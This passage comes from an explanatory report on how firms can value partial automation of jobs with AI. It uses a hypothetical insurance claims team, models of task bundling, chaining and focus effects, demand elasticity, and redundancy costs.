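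A cheaper scenario in the 2024 study gives a rough idea of the remaining cost. It assumes free data and computing, and a small engineering team that costs $165,000 to start and about $123,000 a year, or roughly $720,000 over five years. The share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating then rises from 23% to 49%. The insurer spends about $3.3 million on data entry over five years, so it could easily justify a system for that work on the same terms. It spends only about $550,000 on chasing third parties, so automating that task would be worthwhile only if the system that writes the letters could also send the reminders. A general model can do both, so the hours spent on any one task matter less.

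Each further gain in accuracy probably still costs more than the last, but the firm pays for it differently, by choosing a more expensive model, having a second model check the first, or writing more detailed instructions. An instruction about a common flood clause might correct hundreds of claims a year, while one about a clause in a few old policies might correct three, though both take about as long to write and test. Li and colleagues expect language models to follow the same pattern as vision systems, but they measured it only for vision.

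Ready-made models can also fall well short of what a firm needs. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a study in which people with experience of the relevant jobs graded AI's answers on thousands of text tasks. Between 47% and 73% of the answers were good enough to use without editing, depending on the type of job. The study covered 40 models, so the newest may do better. But even if 73% of letters are fine, a handler who doesn't know which ones has to read them all, so the labour saved is much less than 73%.

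The largest gap in Li and colleagues' model is the time spent finding the AI's mistakes. They assume that a person takes over where the AI stops and works only on what remains. The only benefit of accuracy they count is the labour it saves, so for cover checks the insurer has to add the cost of the errors that get through, such as wrongly refused claims.

One way to reduce checking is to let AI handle some claims alone and give the rest to people. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that it is best to give AI the cases in which it is confident and people the others. Showing people the AI's prediction on those other cases adds little, partly because they make less effort when the AI seems sure. The insurer would choose a confidence level above which claims go through without a handler. It could then lower that level step by step until the next batch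 of claims would cost more in errors than it saved in handlers' time. This is the same stopping rule, with the cost of mistakes in place of the cost of training. Dividing claims this way works only if the AI is usually right when it is confident, which the insurer can test on settled claims.

Li and colleagues also consider each task separately, but AI can often do several consecutive steps with a person checking only the last. If a handler reads the finished letter and would easily notice a wrong date or policy number, the insurer may not need to pay for near-perfect data entry.

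## Testing whether a role's tasks can be separated

The insurer's estimate of 60% assumes that AI can take over data entry, cover checks, letters and reminders without making the rest of the job harder, which may be wrong. A handler who has read the policy and spoken to the garage already knows the claim when the customer rings to complain. If software did that work, the handler has to read the file while the customer waits, which uses up some of the time AI saved. So the insurer also has to find out how much harder the remaining work becomes when each task is taken out of the role.

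### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. AI can either assist a person who still does both tasks, or do its task alone and leave the person with the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a weak bundle, separation is cheap, so AI takes over its task and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, separation is expensive, so AI makes the person better at the work, but a person still provides the whole service. This protects the job and the worker's share of what the customer pays.

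A weak bundle doesn't always mean fewer jobs, since customers may buy more as the price falls. In the model, AI starts to replace workers only once demand is inelastic enough that a lower price no longer brings in many more customers. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* concludes that people in weakly bundled jobs will have plenty of work until then. A claims team probably has less time before this happens, because its workload depends little on price.

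Pay can fall as well. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a July 2026 talk in which Garicano argued that workers should fear unbundling more than automation. Once tasks are easy to separate, AI can take over so much of a job that many more people could do what remains.

Garicano argues in *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter Silicon Continent, that unpredictable demand is one thing that makes a bundle strong. If a firm knew in advance what each customer would need, it could send the easy requests to AI and the hard ones to people. Often it doesn't know, because a call about a late payment may turn out to be about a refused claim. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had been using a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still relied on people to notice what customers were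 not saying outright. A senior manager there told Wu that separating this work from the routine work would mean constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high".

Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist, who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing, but the programmer needs twice as long to debug code that somebody else wrote, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time. An estimate based on a time log would still have put the automatable share at 50%.

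Finally, tasks are harder to separate when they share responsibility for a result. When AI drafts a decision and a person signs it, the firm may be unable to tell where a mistake was made. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim for water damage, the software may have misread the policy, or the handler may have written down the wrong date during a call. Customers, regulators and courts want somebody to answer for the refusal, which is easier if one person handled the whole claim.

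Unpredictability alone does little to protect a job from automation. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's point that every visitor to a front desk wants something different, yet a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because most requests are easy to answer. Simple calls to the claims team, such as those asking whether a form has arrived, may be automated for the same reason.

### Travel agents and accountants

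Travel agents are one of two occupations Garicano contrasts, both of which looked easy to automate. They used to search for flights, compare hotel prices and issue tickets, until customers could do all of this online without needing anything else from an agent. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive trips for a fee. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may have come from low-paid booking clerks leaving, which lifts the average even if nobody gets a raise.

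Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Accountants and Auditors*, counted 1,579,800 of these jobs in 2024 and projected 5% growth by 2034. Accountants spend much of their day on spreadsheets, but they also work out how tax law applies to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on, with legal liability if the audits are wrong.

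The clerks who record transactions and reconcile ledgers have a weaker bundle. The Bureau's page on *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 with median pay of $50,670, and projects that employment will fall by 6%, or 85,600 jobs, by 2035. The two groups work on the same accounts, often for the same employer, so the contrast fits Garicano's argument well. But it is weak evidence, because the growth and decline are forecasts and because the law requires many companies to have an audit, which supports demand for accountants however easy their tasks are to separate.

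### Checking only the end of a chain

Garicano and colleagues' model has only two tasks, but an insurance claim passes through several in a particular order. In the October 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Mert Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps, each of which a person or machine must complete. The insurer's tasks form such a sequence.

A step is manual if a person does it, and augmented if AI does it and a person checks the output. Demirer and colleagues count a step as automated only if AI passes its output straight to another AI step without anyone checking it. An AI chain is a run of AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. In the claims team, AI might log a claim and draft the acknowledgement, and the handler would read only the letter.

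If the output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The person's expected time is therefore

time to check the last step ÷ probability that AI gets every step right

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three consecutive steps. In minutes, their figures are:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check AI's attempt | Chance AI gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
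| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides about each step separately, it gives only step 3 to AI. Checking AI's work on step 1 takes as long as doing the step. AI usually fails at step 2, so the person would spend 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or nearly 12 minutes, on checks to avoid 6 minutes of work. Step 3 takes 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 minutes with AI, so the three steps take 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes.

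In a chain, the person checks only step 3. AI gets all three steps right 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 26% of the time, so the person needs an average of 3.9 checks of 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. The chain takes less than half the time, even though a person does step 2 far better than AI. If a person did step 2, the chain would break, and somebody would have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking step 1.

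This saving depends on the final check catching mistakes from every earlier step and taking no longer than a check of the last step alone. Demirer and colleagues note that a longer chain may take longer to check, but is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. They do not count the cost of unnoticed mistakes, which are the main danger for the insurer. Data entry and routine letters can share one check, because the handler will see most errors in the letter. The letter won't show that a refusal rests on the wrong clause, so cover checks need their own review, even though that breaks the chain.

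### Why the order of the work matters

Two roles with the same tasks can gain different amounts from AI if the tasks come in a different order. Demirer and colleagues show this with two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes a person 8 minutes, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. A hard step takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. Each check of AI's work takes 6 minutes. When easy and hard steps alternate, it is fastest for a person to do everything, which takes 28 minutes. When the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

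In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham compares teaching with tutoring. A teacher prepares a lesson in advance, so AI can do several steps of the preparation in a row. A tutor responds to the student every few moments, and each response interrupts the AI's work. The tasks are similar and would have much the same exposure score.

A firm can often change the order of a role's tasks. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers log a claim, ring the customer to ask when the pipe burst, and then check the cover. AI can do the first and last tasks, but the call separates them. If the insurer put the question on the claim form, AI could do both tasks in a row, and handlers would ring only customers whose answers were unclear. The change costs almost nothing, but the insurer would miss it if it assessed each task by itself.

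Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. They needed to know which tasks AI could do, which it was already doing, and in what order people did them. They combined O*NET's task lists for 872 occupations with human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues' study and with Anthropic's records of Claude use. O*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it. They also used the American Productivity & Quality Center's catalogue of 525 business processes, in which practitioners recorded 13,482 steps in order. The catalogue has no information on AI, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task.

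The researchers predicted that the steps AI does would come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in randomly shuffled data, but most runs were only one step long.

The researchers also expected AI to be more likely to do a step if it did the neighbouring ones. After allowing for the type of work, they compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task just before or after it also went to AI. Tasks two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

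The remaining prediction was that AI would be used less when AI-ready steps were scattered than when they were clustered. This held in the business processes. In the occupations, the estimated effect was close to zero, possibly because the language model's ordering was too rough or because the effect is weaker outside routine business processes.

These are associations, and the data can't show a chain directly. If some people use Claude to collect figures and others use it to write reports, both steps count as done by AI, even if nobody did them together with one check at the end. The records also don't show whether a person checked the output. The tests give some evidence that neighbouring tasks matter, but the insurer will learn more from timing a chain on its own claims.

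### Broad roles and narrow ones

Once AI has taken over some tasks, the firm has to decide how to divide the rest among workers. Narrow roles require more hand-offs, while broad roles require skills that workers use only part of the time. Demirer and colleagues calculate a role's cost by multiplying the skill it needs by the time it takes, including the time spent handing work over.

In their example, three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work over after the first task takes 3 hours, because the next person has to learn a lot about the case. Handing it over after the second takes half an hour.

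| How the firm divides the tasks | Cost if hand-offs were free | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One person does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One person does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 |

If hand-offs took no time, three specialists would be by far the cheapest option. Because they do take time, the best design combines the first two tasks into one job and splits the work where the hand-off is short. An insurer dividing a claim between people should likewise split it at a natural break, such as after it has agreed the payment, and not halfway through a dispute.

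The model probably makes broad roles look too expensive. It adds up the skills each task needs as if none overlapped, but a handler who knows the policies well enough to check cover already knows much of what a dispute requires. Demirer and colleagues accept that skills overlap in practice and leave this out to keep the model simple. The model also omits an advantage of narrow roles, the focus effect, in which quality rises when people spend the same hours on fewer tasks.

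AI can favour broad roles by reducing the skill some tasks need, so that one person can cover more of them at a lower wage. It can also favour narrow roles by summarising the case for the next person, which makes hand-offs cheaper. Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction, so a firm has to measure its own skill and hand-off costs.

In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), the effect of automation on a job depends on the kind of machine. A machine with standard inputs and outputs, which anyone can operate, tends to split the job. A machine that works well only for someone who knows the case tends to widen that person's job. AI that only makes it easier to take over a case from a colleague can change who does which tasks without automating any of them.

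How a firm recombines the remaining tasks also changes which skills it pays for. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans showed that a skill that didn't affect pay before AI can become the main one an employer pays for afterwards. If handlers spend most of their time on calls and disputes, the insurer may start to pay for patience and negotiation, which it used to get from some handlers at no extra cost. Strong bundles can also protect senior staff at the expense of juniors. If clerks enter data for an insurer's handlers, the clerks may lose their jobs while the handlers keep theirs. This is all theoretical, and Gans argues that researchers have to observe how firms regroup tasks, because exposure scores can't be used to infer this.

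Freelance work offers some early evidence, because clients write a new task list for every project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared job postings that involve AI with other postings. The AI-related postings listed slightly more tasks on average (3.35 against 3.19). Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in the others. Nearly all of these unusual pairs combined two tasks that were each common before.

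Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but the posted hourly rate was only about 1.5% higher. So clients were buying larger projects at nearly the same hourly rate. From early 2023 to early 2025, postings for content writing, which a client can easily separate from other work, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall.

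Because the comparison is between different projects, it can't show that AI made any given job broader. A client who wants a chatbot may simply need more work than one who wants a logo. Chinese job advertisements are similarly ambiguous. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million of them, found technical tasks appearing more often alongside coordination, documentation and compliance, but the researchers warn that employers may only have added stock phrases.

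### Questions to ask about each task

Before it takes a task out of a role, a firm can ask:

- Can we tell in advance which cases will need a person?
- Does doing this task make people faster or better at another one?
- If AI gets it wrong, will a later check show the mistake, and who will answer for it?
- Which tasks come before and after it, and could we change the order so that one check covers several?
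- How many minutes does the next person need to pick up the case?

For the claims team, the answers might look like this:

| Task | What ties it to the rest of the role | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | Very little, and most mistakes show up in the letter | Put it in a chain with routine letters |
| Cover checks | Handlers use what they learn in calls and disputes, and mistakes are hard to see later | Have AI read the policy and the claim's own handler check the result |
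| Letters | Little for routine letters, more for refusals | Have AI draft them all and a handler read them |
| Chasing third parties | Very little | Leave it to AI |
| Calls | Nobody knows in advance what the customer will raise | Keep them with handlers, apart from simple questions about progress |
| Disputed claims | They draw on everything else in the file | Keep them with handlers |

The cover checks are the hardest case, because AI can do most of the work but handlers still need the knowledge. The insurer might want to give the remaining three hours a week of checking to a small separate team. It can try this on a random half of its claims for a few months and compare how long calls and disputes take in the two halves.

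Suppose the trial shows that disputes still take each handler four hours a week when handlers check their own claims, but six hours when someone else checks them. With a separate checking team, AI would free 22 hours of the original 40-hour week instead of 24, cutting the automatable share from 60% to 55%. The same volume of claims would need 18 people instead of 16. Three of the 18 would be checkers. If the other 15 cost $60,000 a year each, this arrangement would break even with 16 handlers only if the insurer could employ the checkers for $20,000 a year each.

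## Valuing the time that automation frees

If the handlers who take the calls also review the AI's cover checks, AI frees 24 hours of each handler's 40-hour week. That is 960 hours a week across the team of 40, for which the insurer pays $1.44 million a year. The insurer can easily calculate the wages it could save by cutting jobs, but the freed hours are harder to value. They have value only if handlers can do the remaining work better, or do more of it, and the insurer earns or saves money as a result.

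### Better work

Some work is only as good as its weakest part. A claims handler can read the policy correctly and write a clear letter, but the customer will still complain if the payment is too low. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled such work by multiplying the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. He called it the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed number of hours who hands some tasks to a machine.

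The newsletter aleximas sets out the steps. A job has n equally important tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. The worker does best by giving every task the same time. If that produces a quality of q on each task, then

output before = q^n

Now the firm automates k of the tasks with machines of quality θ. The worker spreads the same hours over the n − k tasks that remain, so each gets n ÷ (n − k) times as much time as before, and its quality rises in proportion:

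output after = θ^k × (q × n ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Let s be the share of tasks automated, k ÷ n, which is also the share of working time because the tasks take equal time. Let m be the machine's quality relative to the worker's old quality, θ ÷ q. Dividing the second line by the first shows that output rises if

m > (1 − s)^((1 − s) ÷ s)

For a job with ten tasks, the condition gives these minimum qualities:

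| Tasks automated | Time on each remaining task, compared with before | Machine quality needed (worker's old quality = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.11 times | 0.39 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 times | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times | 0.77 |

A machine that is only 39% as good as the worker at one of ten tasks can raise output because the worker's freed time improves each of the other nine by 11%, and 1.11 multiplied by itself nine times is about 2.6. This focus effect weakens as automation spreads, since fewer tasks are left to improve and the machines' shortcomings multiply across more automated tasks. Gans connects the effect to a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will fill their days with the other 10%. In the model, this raises output only if the machines reach 77% of the worker's old quality on all nine automated tasks.

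The worker's old quality is a low standard, because the worker had only a tenth of the week for each task. But the condition does not include the machine's price. Even if output rises by 20%, the firm loses money if the machine costs more than the extra output is worth.

The model also assumes, generously, that doubling the time on a task doubles its quality. If quality rose only with the square root of time, so that twice the time made the work 41% better, the three figures in the table would become 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to match the worker. The insurer's handlers spend ten hours a week on calls and disputes, and would spend 34 if all the freed time went there. The first few extra hours would probably help a lot, because handlers could ring people before they rang to complain, but the calls seem very unlikely to become more than three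 times as good.

Gans and Goldfarb find that where the focus effect is strong, workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up the tasks AI can do, overstate how many people AI will displace from such jobs. The effect on pay is harder to predict when machines come close to doing the whole job. Gans points out that the worker's contribution may then be worth more than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to paying for it.

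### Why firms automate several tasks at once

Because a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, the gain from automating one task depends on how many others the firm has already automated. Suppose a job has ten tasks and a machine can do each at 70% of the worker's old quality. Each machine costs as much as the worker's whole original output was worth. That is a high price, but the gains in this model are also large. All values in the table are in units of that original output.

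| Tasks automated | Output | Cost of machines | Output minus machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 3 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 5.15 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 5 | 0.38 |

A firm that tried one machine would lose money and might stop there, although three together would be profitable. At first, each added machine brings a larger gain than the one before, because it frees time for tasks that the earlier machines have already made more valuable. At a quality of 65%, no number of machines would be profitable, so a small improvement in quality takes the firm from no machines to three. Gans and Goldfarb use this reasoning to explain why firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

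Other researchers get jumps for other reasons. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, they come from the order of the steps, because a better AI system may bring little benefit until it is reliable enough to complete a longer chain. In *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, they arise because doing one task makes people better at related ones. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few in a group adds little or nothing to output. Once the machine can do the rest of the group, workers no longer need the practice and the firm can use the automation fully. For example, if handlers stay good at disputes by checking cover, the insurer may gain little from automated cover checks until AI can also help with disputes.

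A firm has far more reason to automate the last task in a job than one task among many. aleximas imagines a firm that can automate a task for $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. aleximas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have a higher exposure score but seven or eight tasks that depend on one another.

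For the insurer, the practical consequence is that it should cost its four automatable tasks together as well as one by one.

### What happened when firms adopted AI

If workers can move their time to tasks AI doesn't affect, jobs should survive better when AI affects a few tasks heavily than when it affects all of them a little. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, using data on publicly traded American companies up to 2023. They searched online CVs for employees who had built or adapted AI systems at each company, and had a language model extract what the systems were used for. This gave more than a million uses from about 500,000 positions. They then matched the uses to O*NET's tasks by similarity of meaning, so an accountant at a bank and an accountant at a supermarket chain could have different exposure to AI.

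They first checked whether AI was replacing people's work on the matched tasks. It seems to have been, because companies' job advertisements mentioned the related skills less often in later years. A task with one standard deviation more exposure, a fairly typical gap between tasks, had about 2% less demand for its skills five years later. Claims adjusters were one of the clearer cases, with steep drops in demand for skills in reviewing documents and investigating claims.

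For each job, the researchers then calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure is, measured by how far the tasks differ from the average. If AI can do half of a job's tasks completely and none of the others, average exposure is 50% and concentration is high. If it can do half of every task, the average is the same but concentration is zero. Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of what a service agent does, with software that files expense reports, which removes one chore and leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

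A simple comparison would be misleading because companies that adopt AI tend to be larger and more profitable to begin with. The researchers instead used the fact that companies keep recruiting from the same universities. When those universities began to produce more AI specialists, their regular employers could adopt AI more cheaply, whatever their own prospects. State Street and BNY Mellon, for instance, are similar financial companies, but State Street hires mainly from New England and BNY Mellon from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey.

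On this basis, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of the company's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. When both rose together, concentration offset roughly half of the loss. They often rise together because AI that affects a job strongly tends to affect some parts of it more than others.

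One standard deviation more AI use also added 9.7 percentage points to companies' sales growth over five years and 6.8 points to their employment growth. When the researchers combined the three effects, the overall changes were small. Business and financial occupations lost about 2% of their employment share, and legal occupations gained 7.6%.

This is the best evidence that the focus effect matters outside a theoretical model, but it is indirect. The researchers had data on who worked where, but not on how people spent their time or whether their work improved. Their method compares jobs with one another, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The data also end before most companies used generative AI. A forecasting tool from 2018 might do one of an analyst's tasks, whereas a current AI model can help with nearly all of them. If exposure is now less concentrated,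 workers have fewer untouched tasks to move to, and the protection should be weaker. The insurer's handlers still have fairly concentrated exposure, since AI does most of the work on four tasks and none on calls and disputes.

### More work

Freed time can also go into producing more, if lower prices bring in enough extra customers. How many jobs remain depends on three numbers: the share of the work AI takes over, s; labour's share of the product's price, which economists often write as λ; and the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Each unit of output now needs only 1 − s times as much labour. Labour made up λ of the price, so the cost falls by λ × s. If the firm passes on the whole saving, the new price is 1 − λs times the old one, and sales rise to (1 − λs)^(−ε) times their old level. Multiplying the labour per unit by the number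 of units gives

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − s) × (1 − λs)^(−ε)

With 40% of the work automated, a firm that had 100 people doing it would need this many afterwards:

| Elasticity of demand | Labour is the whole price (λ = 1) | Labour is half the price (λ = 0.5) | Labour is a fifth of the price (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 | 63 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 65 |
| 2 | 167 | 94 | 71 |
| 3 | 278 | 117 | 77 |

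When labour accounts for the whole price, a firm hires if its elasticity of demand is above 1 and cuts jobs if it is below 1. People often use 1 as the dividing line, as aleximas does, but the line is higher when labour is only part of the price. If labour is half the price, saving 40% of it makes the product only 20% cheaper, and jobs hold steady only if the elasticity is about 2.3. Few firms can assume that a 1% price cut will raise sales by more than 2%.

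The formula also assumes that the AI costs nothing and that customers get the whole saving. If the AI costs 5% of the old price, the price falls by 15% instead of 20%, and the elasticity needed rises from 2.3 to 3.1. If the AI is free but the firm keeps half the saving as profit, the elasticity needed is 4.8. Customers may also buy more because the service has improved, which the formula leaves out. To include this, the firm can multiply the result by the factor by which it expects sales to grow at an unchanged price.

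Cutting prices would create little work for the insurer's claims handlers, because most of a premium goes on the claims themselves and little on handling them. If handlers' pay is 5% of the premium and AI takes over 60% of their work, the insurer can cut premiums by 3%. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, it would sell about 6% more policies and need 17 handlers instead of 16. To keep all 40 busy on claims, it would need an elasticity of about 30.

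### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation because demand grew. Cash machines spread across the United States in the 1980s. According to Fortune (2026), each branch then needed fewer tellers and became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

The technology trade association CCIA cites figures from the economist James Bessen showing that the number of tellers rose from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, while banks installed about 400,000 cash machines. Even on those figures, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce, which grew considerably faster. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time helping customers with complicated needs and selling financial products, so banks were using some of the freed time for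 better work. The lower cost of running a branch probably doesn't explain all of the growth in teller jobs, because governments were also relaxing restrictions on where banks could open.

The number of tellers then fell. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has dropped by nearly 30% since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects the number to fall another 13% by 2035. A 30% drop to about that level would mean there were roughly 490,000 tellers in 2010. This is well below Bessen's figure, so the sources must define the job differently, though they show the same trend.

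The Burning Glass Institute attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run while customers still needed them. Phones then let customers pay bills and move money without visiting a branch, so saving on tellers could not bring them back. Other firms that keep people on to serve growing demand face the same risk, because a later technology could remove that demand. An insurer that trains its claims handlers to make more calls should find out whether customers want calls or would rather settle small claims on an app.

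The 30 years of stability still mattered to the people who had the jobs, because a teller in mid-career in 1985 could retire before the decline began.

### One firm's customers and the whole market's

A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can take customers from competitors. For example, labour might make up half of a translation agency's price, and AI might take over 40% of that labour. If the agency cuts its prices by 20% while its rivals don't, it might face an elasticity of 4. It would then sell 2.4 times as many translations and need 46% more translators.

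Once the rivals buy the same software and cut their prices too, customers have no reason to switch. The only remaining gain in sales comes from the extra translation people order because it is cheaper everywhere. If the elasticity of the whole market is 0.8, sales rise by about 20% and the typical agency needs 28% fewer translators than before AI. The first agency to adopt the software could hire for two years and then have to cut jobs, even if it made no mistakes.

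Some of the employment growth that Hampole and colleagues found among companies using AI may have come from customers taken from rivals. They compared adopters with other companies, so they can't separate those customers from new ones. Some of their results suggest that employment in a job depends a lot on whether its employers adopt AI. Food preparation and serving jobs lost 4.6% of their employment share, although AI did almost none of the work, largely because restaurants and similar employers seldom adopted it and grew more slowly.

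A firm valuing the time that AI frees should make two estimates of demand, one for the period before competitors catch up and one for afterwards. That first period may last only a few months if the AI is a ready-made product that anyone can buy.

### Work that nobody buys

Many teams have no customers outside the firm. A payroll department has to pay everyone the company employs, and that number doesn't rise because payslips have become cheaper to produce. Its elasticity is close to zero, so the formula reduces to 1 − s. If AI takes over 40% of the work, the department needs 60% of the people, unless the company is growing or the department can use the freed time to improve payroll.

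Once payslips are correct, spending more time on them adds little value. There may be valuable related work, such as finding out why overtime costs keep rising or answering tax questions from staff abroad, but not everyone in the department will be able to do it. As with the accounting clerks that Autor and Thompson (2026) describe in *Beyond Job Displacement*, the work that remains may need more expertise than some of the staff have. A payroll clerk whose main skill was fast, accurate typing would have more time but little useful work to fill it.

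The same is true of legal, finance and IT support teams, except where a queue shows that people want more than the team can deliver. If colleagues wait three weeks for the legal department to review a contract, AI can let the lawyers review more contracts without any change in price, at least until the queue is gone.

The claims team is in much the same position, because no one buys claims handling by itself. Most of the value of the handlers' freed time therefore has to come from handling claims better, for example by keeping customers who would have left, recovering money from whoever caused the damage, or stopping overpayments.

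### What one more hour is worth

To compare using the freed hours with saving them, the insurer has to express both in money. A handler's hour costs about $29. Suppose handlers use their first freed hours to call customers whose claims have stalled, and make four calls an hour. If one call in 20 keeps a customer who would otherwise have left, and each customer kept is worth $230 in profit, an hour of calls brings in 4 ÷ 20 × $230 = $46, or about 1.6 times what it costs. The insurer should count profit rather than premiums because it has to pay the future claims of the customers it keeps.

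The next hours of calls will be worth less, because handlers will already have called the customers most likely to leave and will move on to people who were going to stay anyway. When only one call in 32 keeps a customer, an hour brings in $29, which just covers its cost. Returns also fall in other uses of the time, because a sensible team starts with the largest recoveries and the most suspicious invoices.

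In the example, the first freed hour is worth 1.6 times its cost, and the value falls by 0.02 for each percentage point of the team's time that AI frees:

value of the next hour ÷ its cost = 1.6 − 0.02 × percentage of team time already freed

One percentage point of the team's time costs $24,000 a year, so the first point is worth about $38,000.

| Team time already freed | Value of the next hour, compared with its cost | Value in dollars |
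|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | $46 |
| 10% | 1.4 | $40 |
| 20% | 1.2 | $35 |
| 30% | 1.0 | $29 |
| 40% | 0.8 | $23 |
| 60% | 0.4 | $12 |

The value reaches 1.0 at 30%, the break-even share before the insurer counts the cost of cutting posts or redesigning the roles. The table also assumes that every freed hour goes to the new work, but in practice some of that time is lost.

The starting value and the rate of decline are invented, and the line is straight only for convenience. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the gain from each additional automated task rises at first, so the line for a job whose tasks depend heavily on one another might rise before it falls. A payroll department's line might start below 1.0. The line for a law firm with many clients who have put off getting advice might stay above 1.0 until AI had freed half the team's time.

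If the first hour were worth 1.2 times its cost instead of 1.6, and the value fell at the same rate, it would reach 1.0 when AI had freed 10% of the team's time instead of 30%. The insurer could estimate the first hour's value better by giving ten randomly chosen handlers four hours a week to call customers with stalled claims, then comparing renewals and complaints among their customers with those among the other 30 handlers' customers. Doubling the hours after a few months would show how quickly the value falls. Because renewals happen only once a year, the results would take at least a year.

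## Counting what a redundancy saves and costs

If the insurer can't find work that justifies the cost of the freed hours, it can stop paying for them only by ending whole posts. A redundancy saves money every year after a one-off cost, and both amounts are easy to misjudge.

### The costs that stop

Each handler costs the insurer $60,000 a year. Suppose $46,000 of this is pay, $3,500 is payroll tax, $9,000 is health insurance, pension contributions and other benefits, and $1,500 is equipment and software licences. All of these costs stop when the post ends.

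A finance department may use a larger figure, because it adds a share of the rent, the managers' salaries and the IT department to the cost of each employee. If that brings the cost to $72,000, the insurer still pays the extra $12,000 after a handler leaves, because the lease continues and the team still has a manager. Over 20 posts, counting it would overstate the saving by $240,000 a year. A large cut may let the insurer give up a floor of the building or a team leader's post, and it can count those savings from the date they begin.

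The insurer pays to run the AI whether it cuts jobs or keeps everyone, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between the two. It does affect whether automation saves money at all, especially where wages are low. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* that a call-centre agent in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a well-supported voice AI costs 4 to 9. They describe the agent as four to five times as expensive, but these ranges suggest about twice.

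The consultancy Gartner forecasts that AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer query by 2030, as vendors stop subsidising their prices. Many offshore agents cost less than that. The forecast may well be wrong, but if prices do rise that far, a firm that has kept nobody who can do the work would have little choice but to pay.

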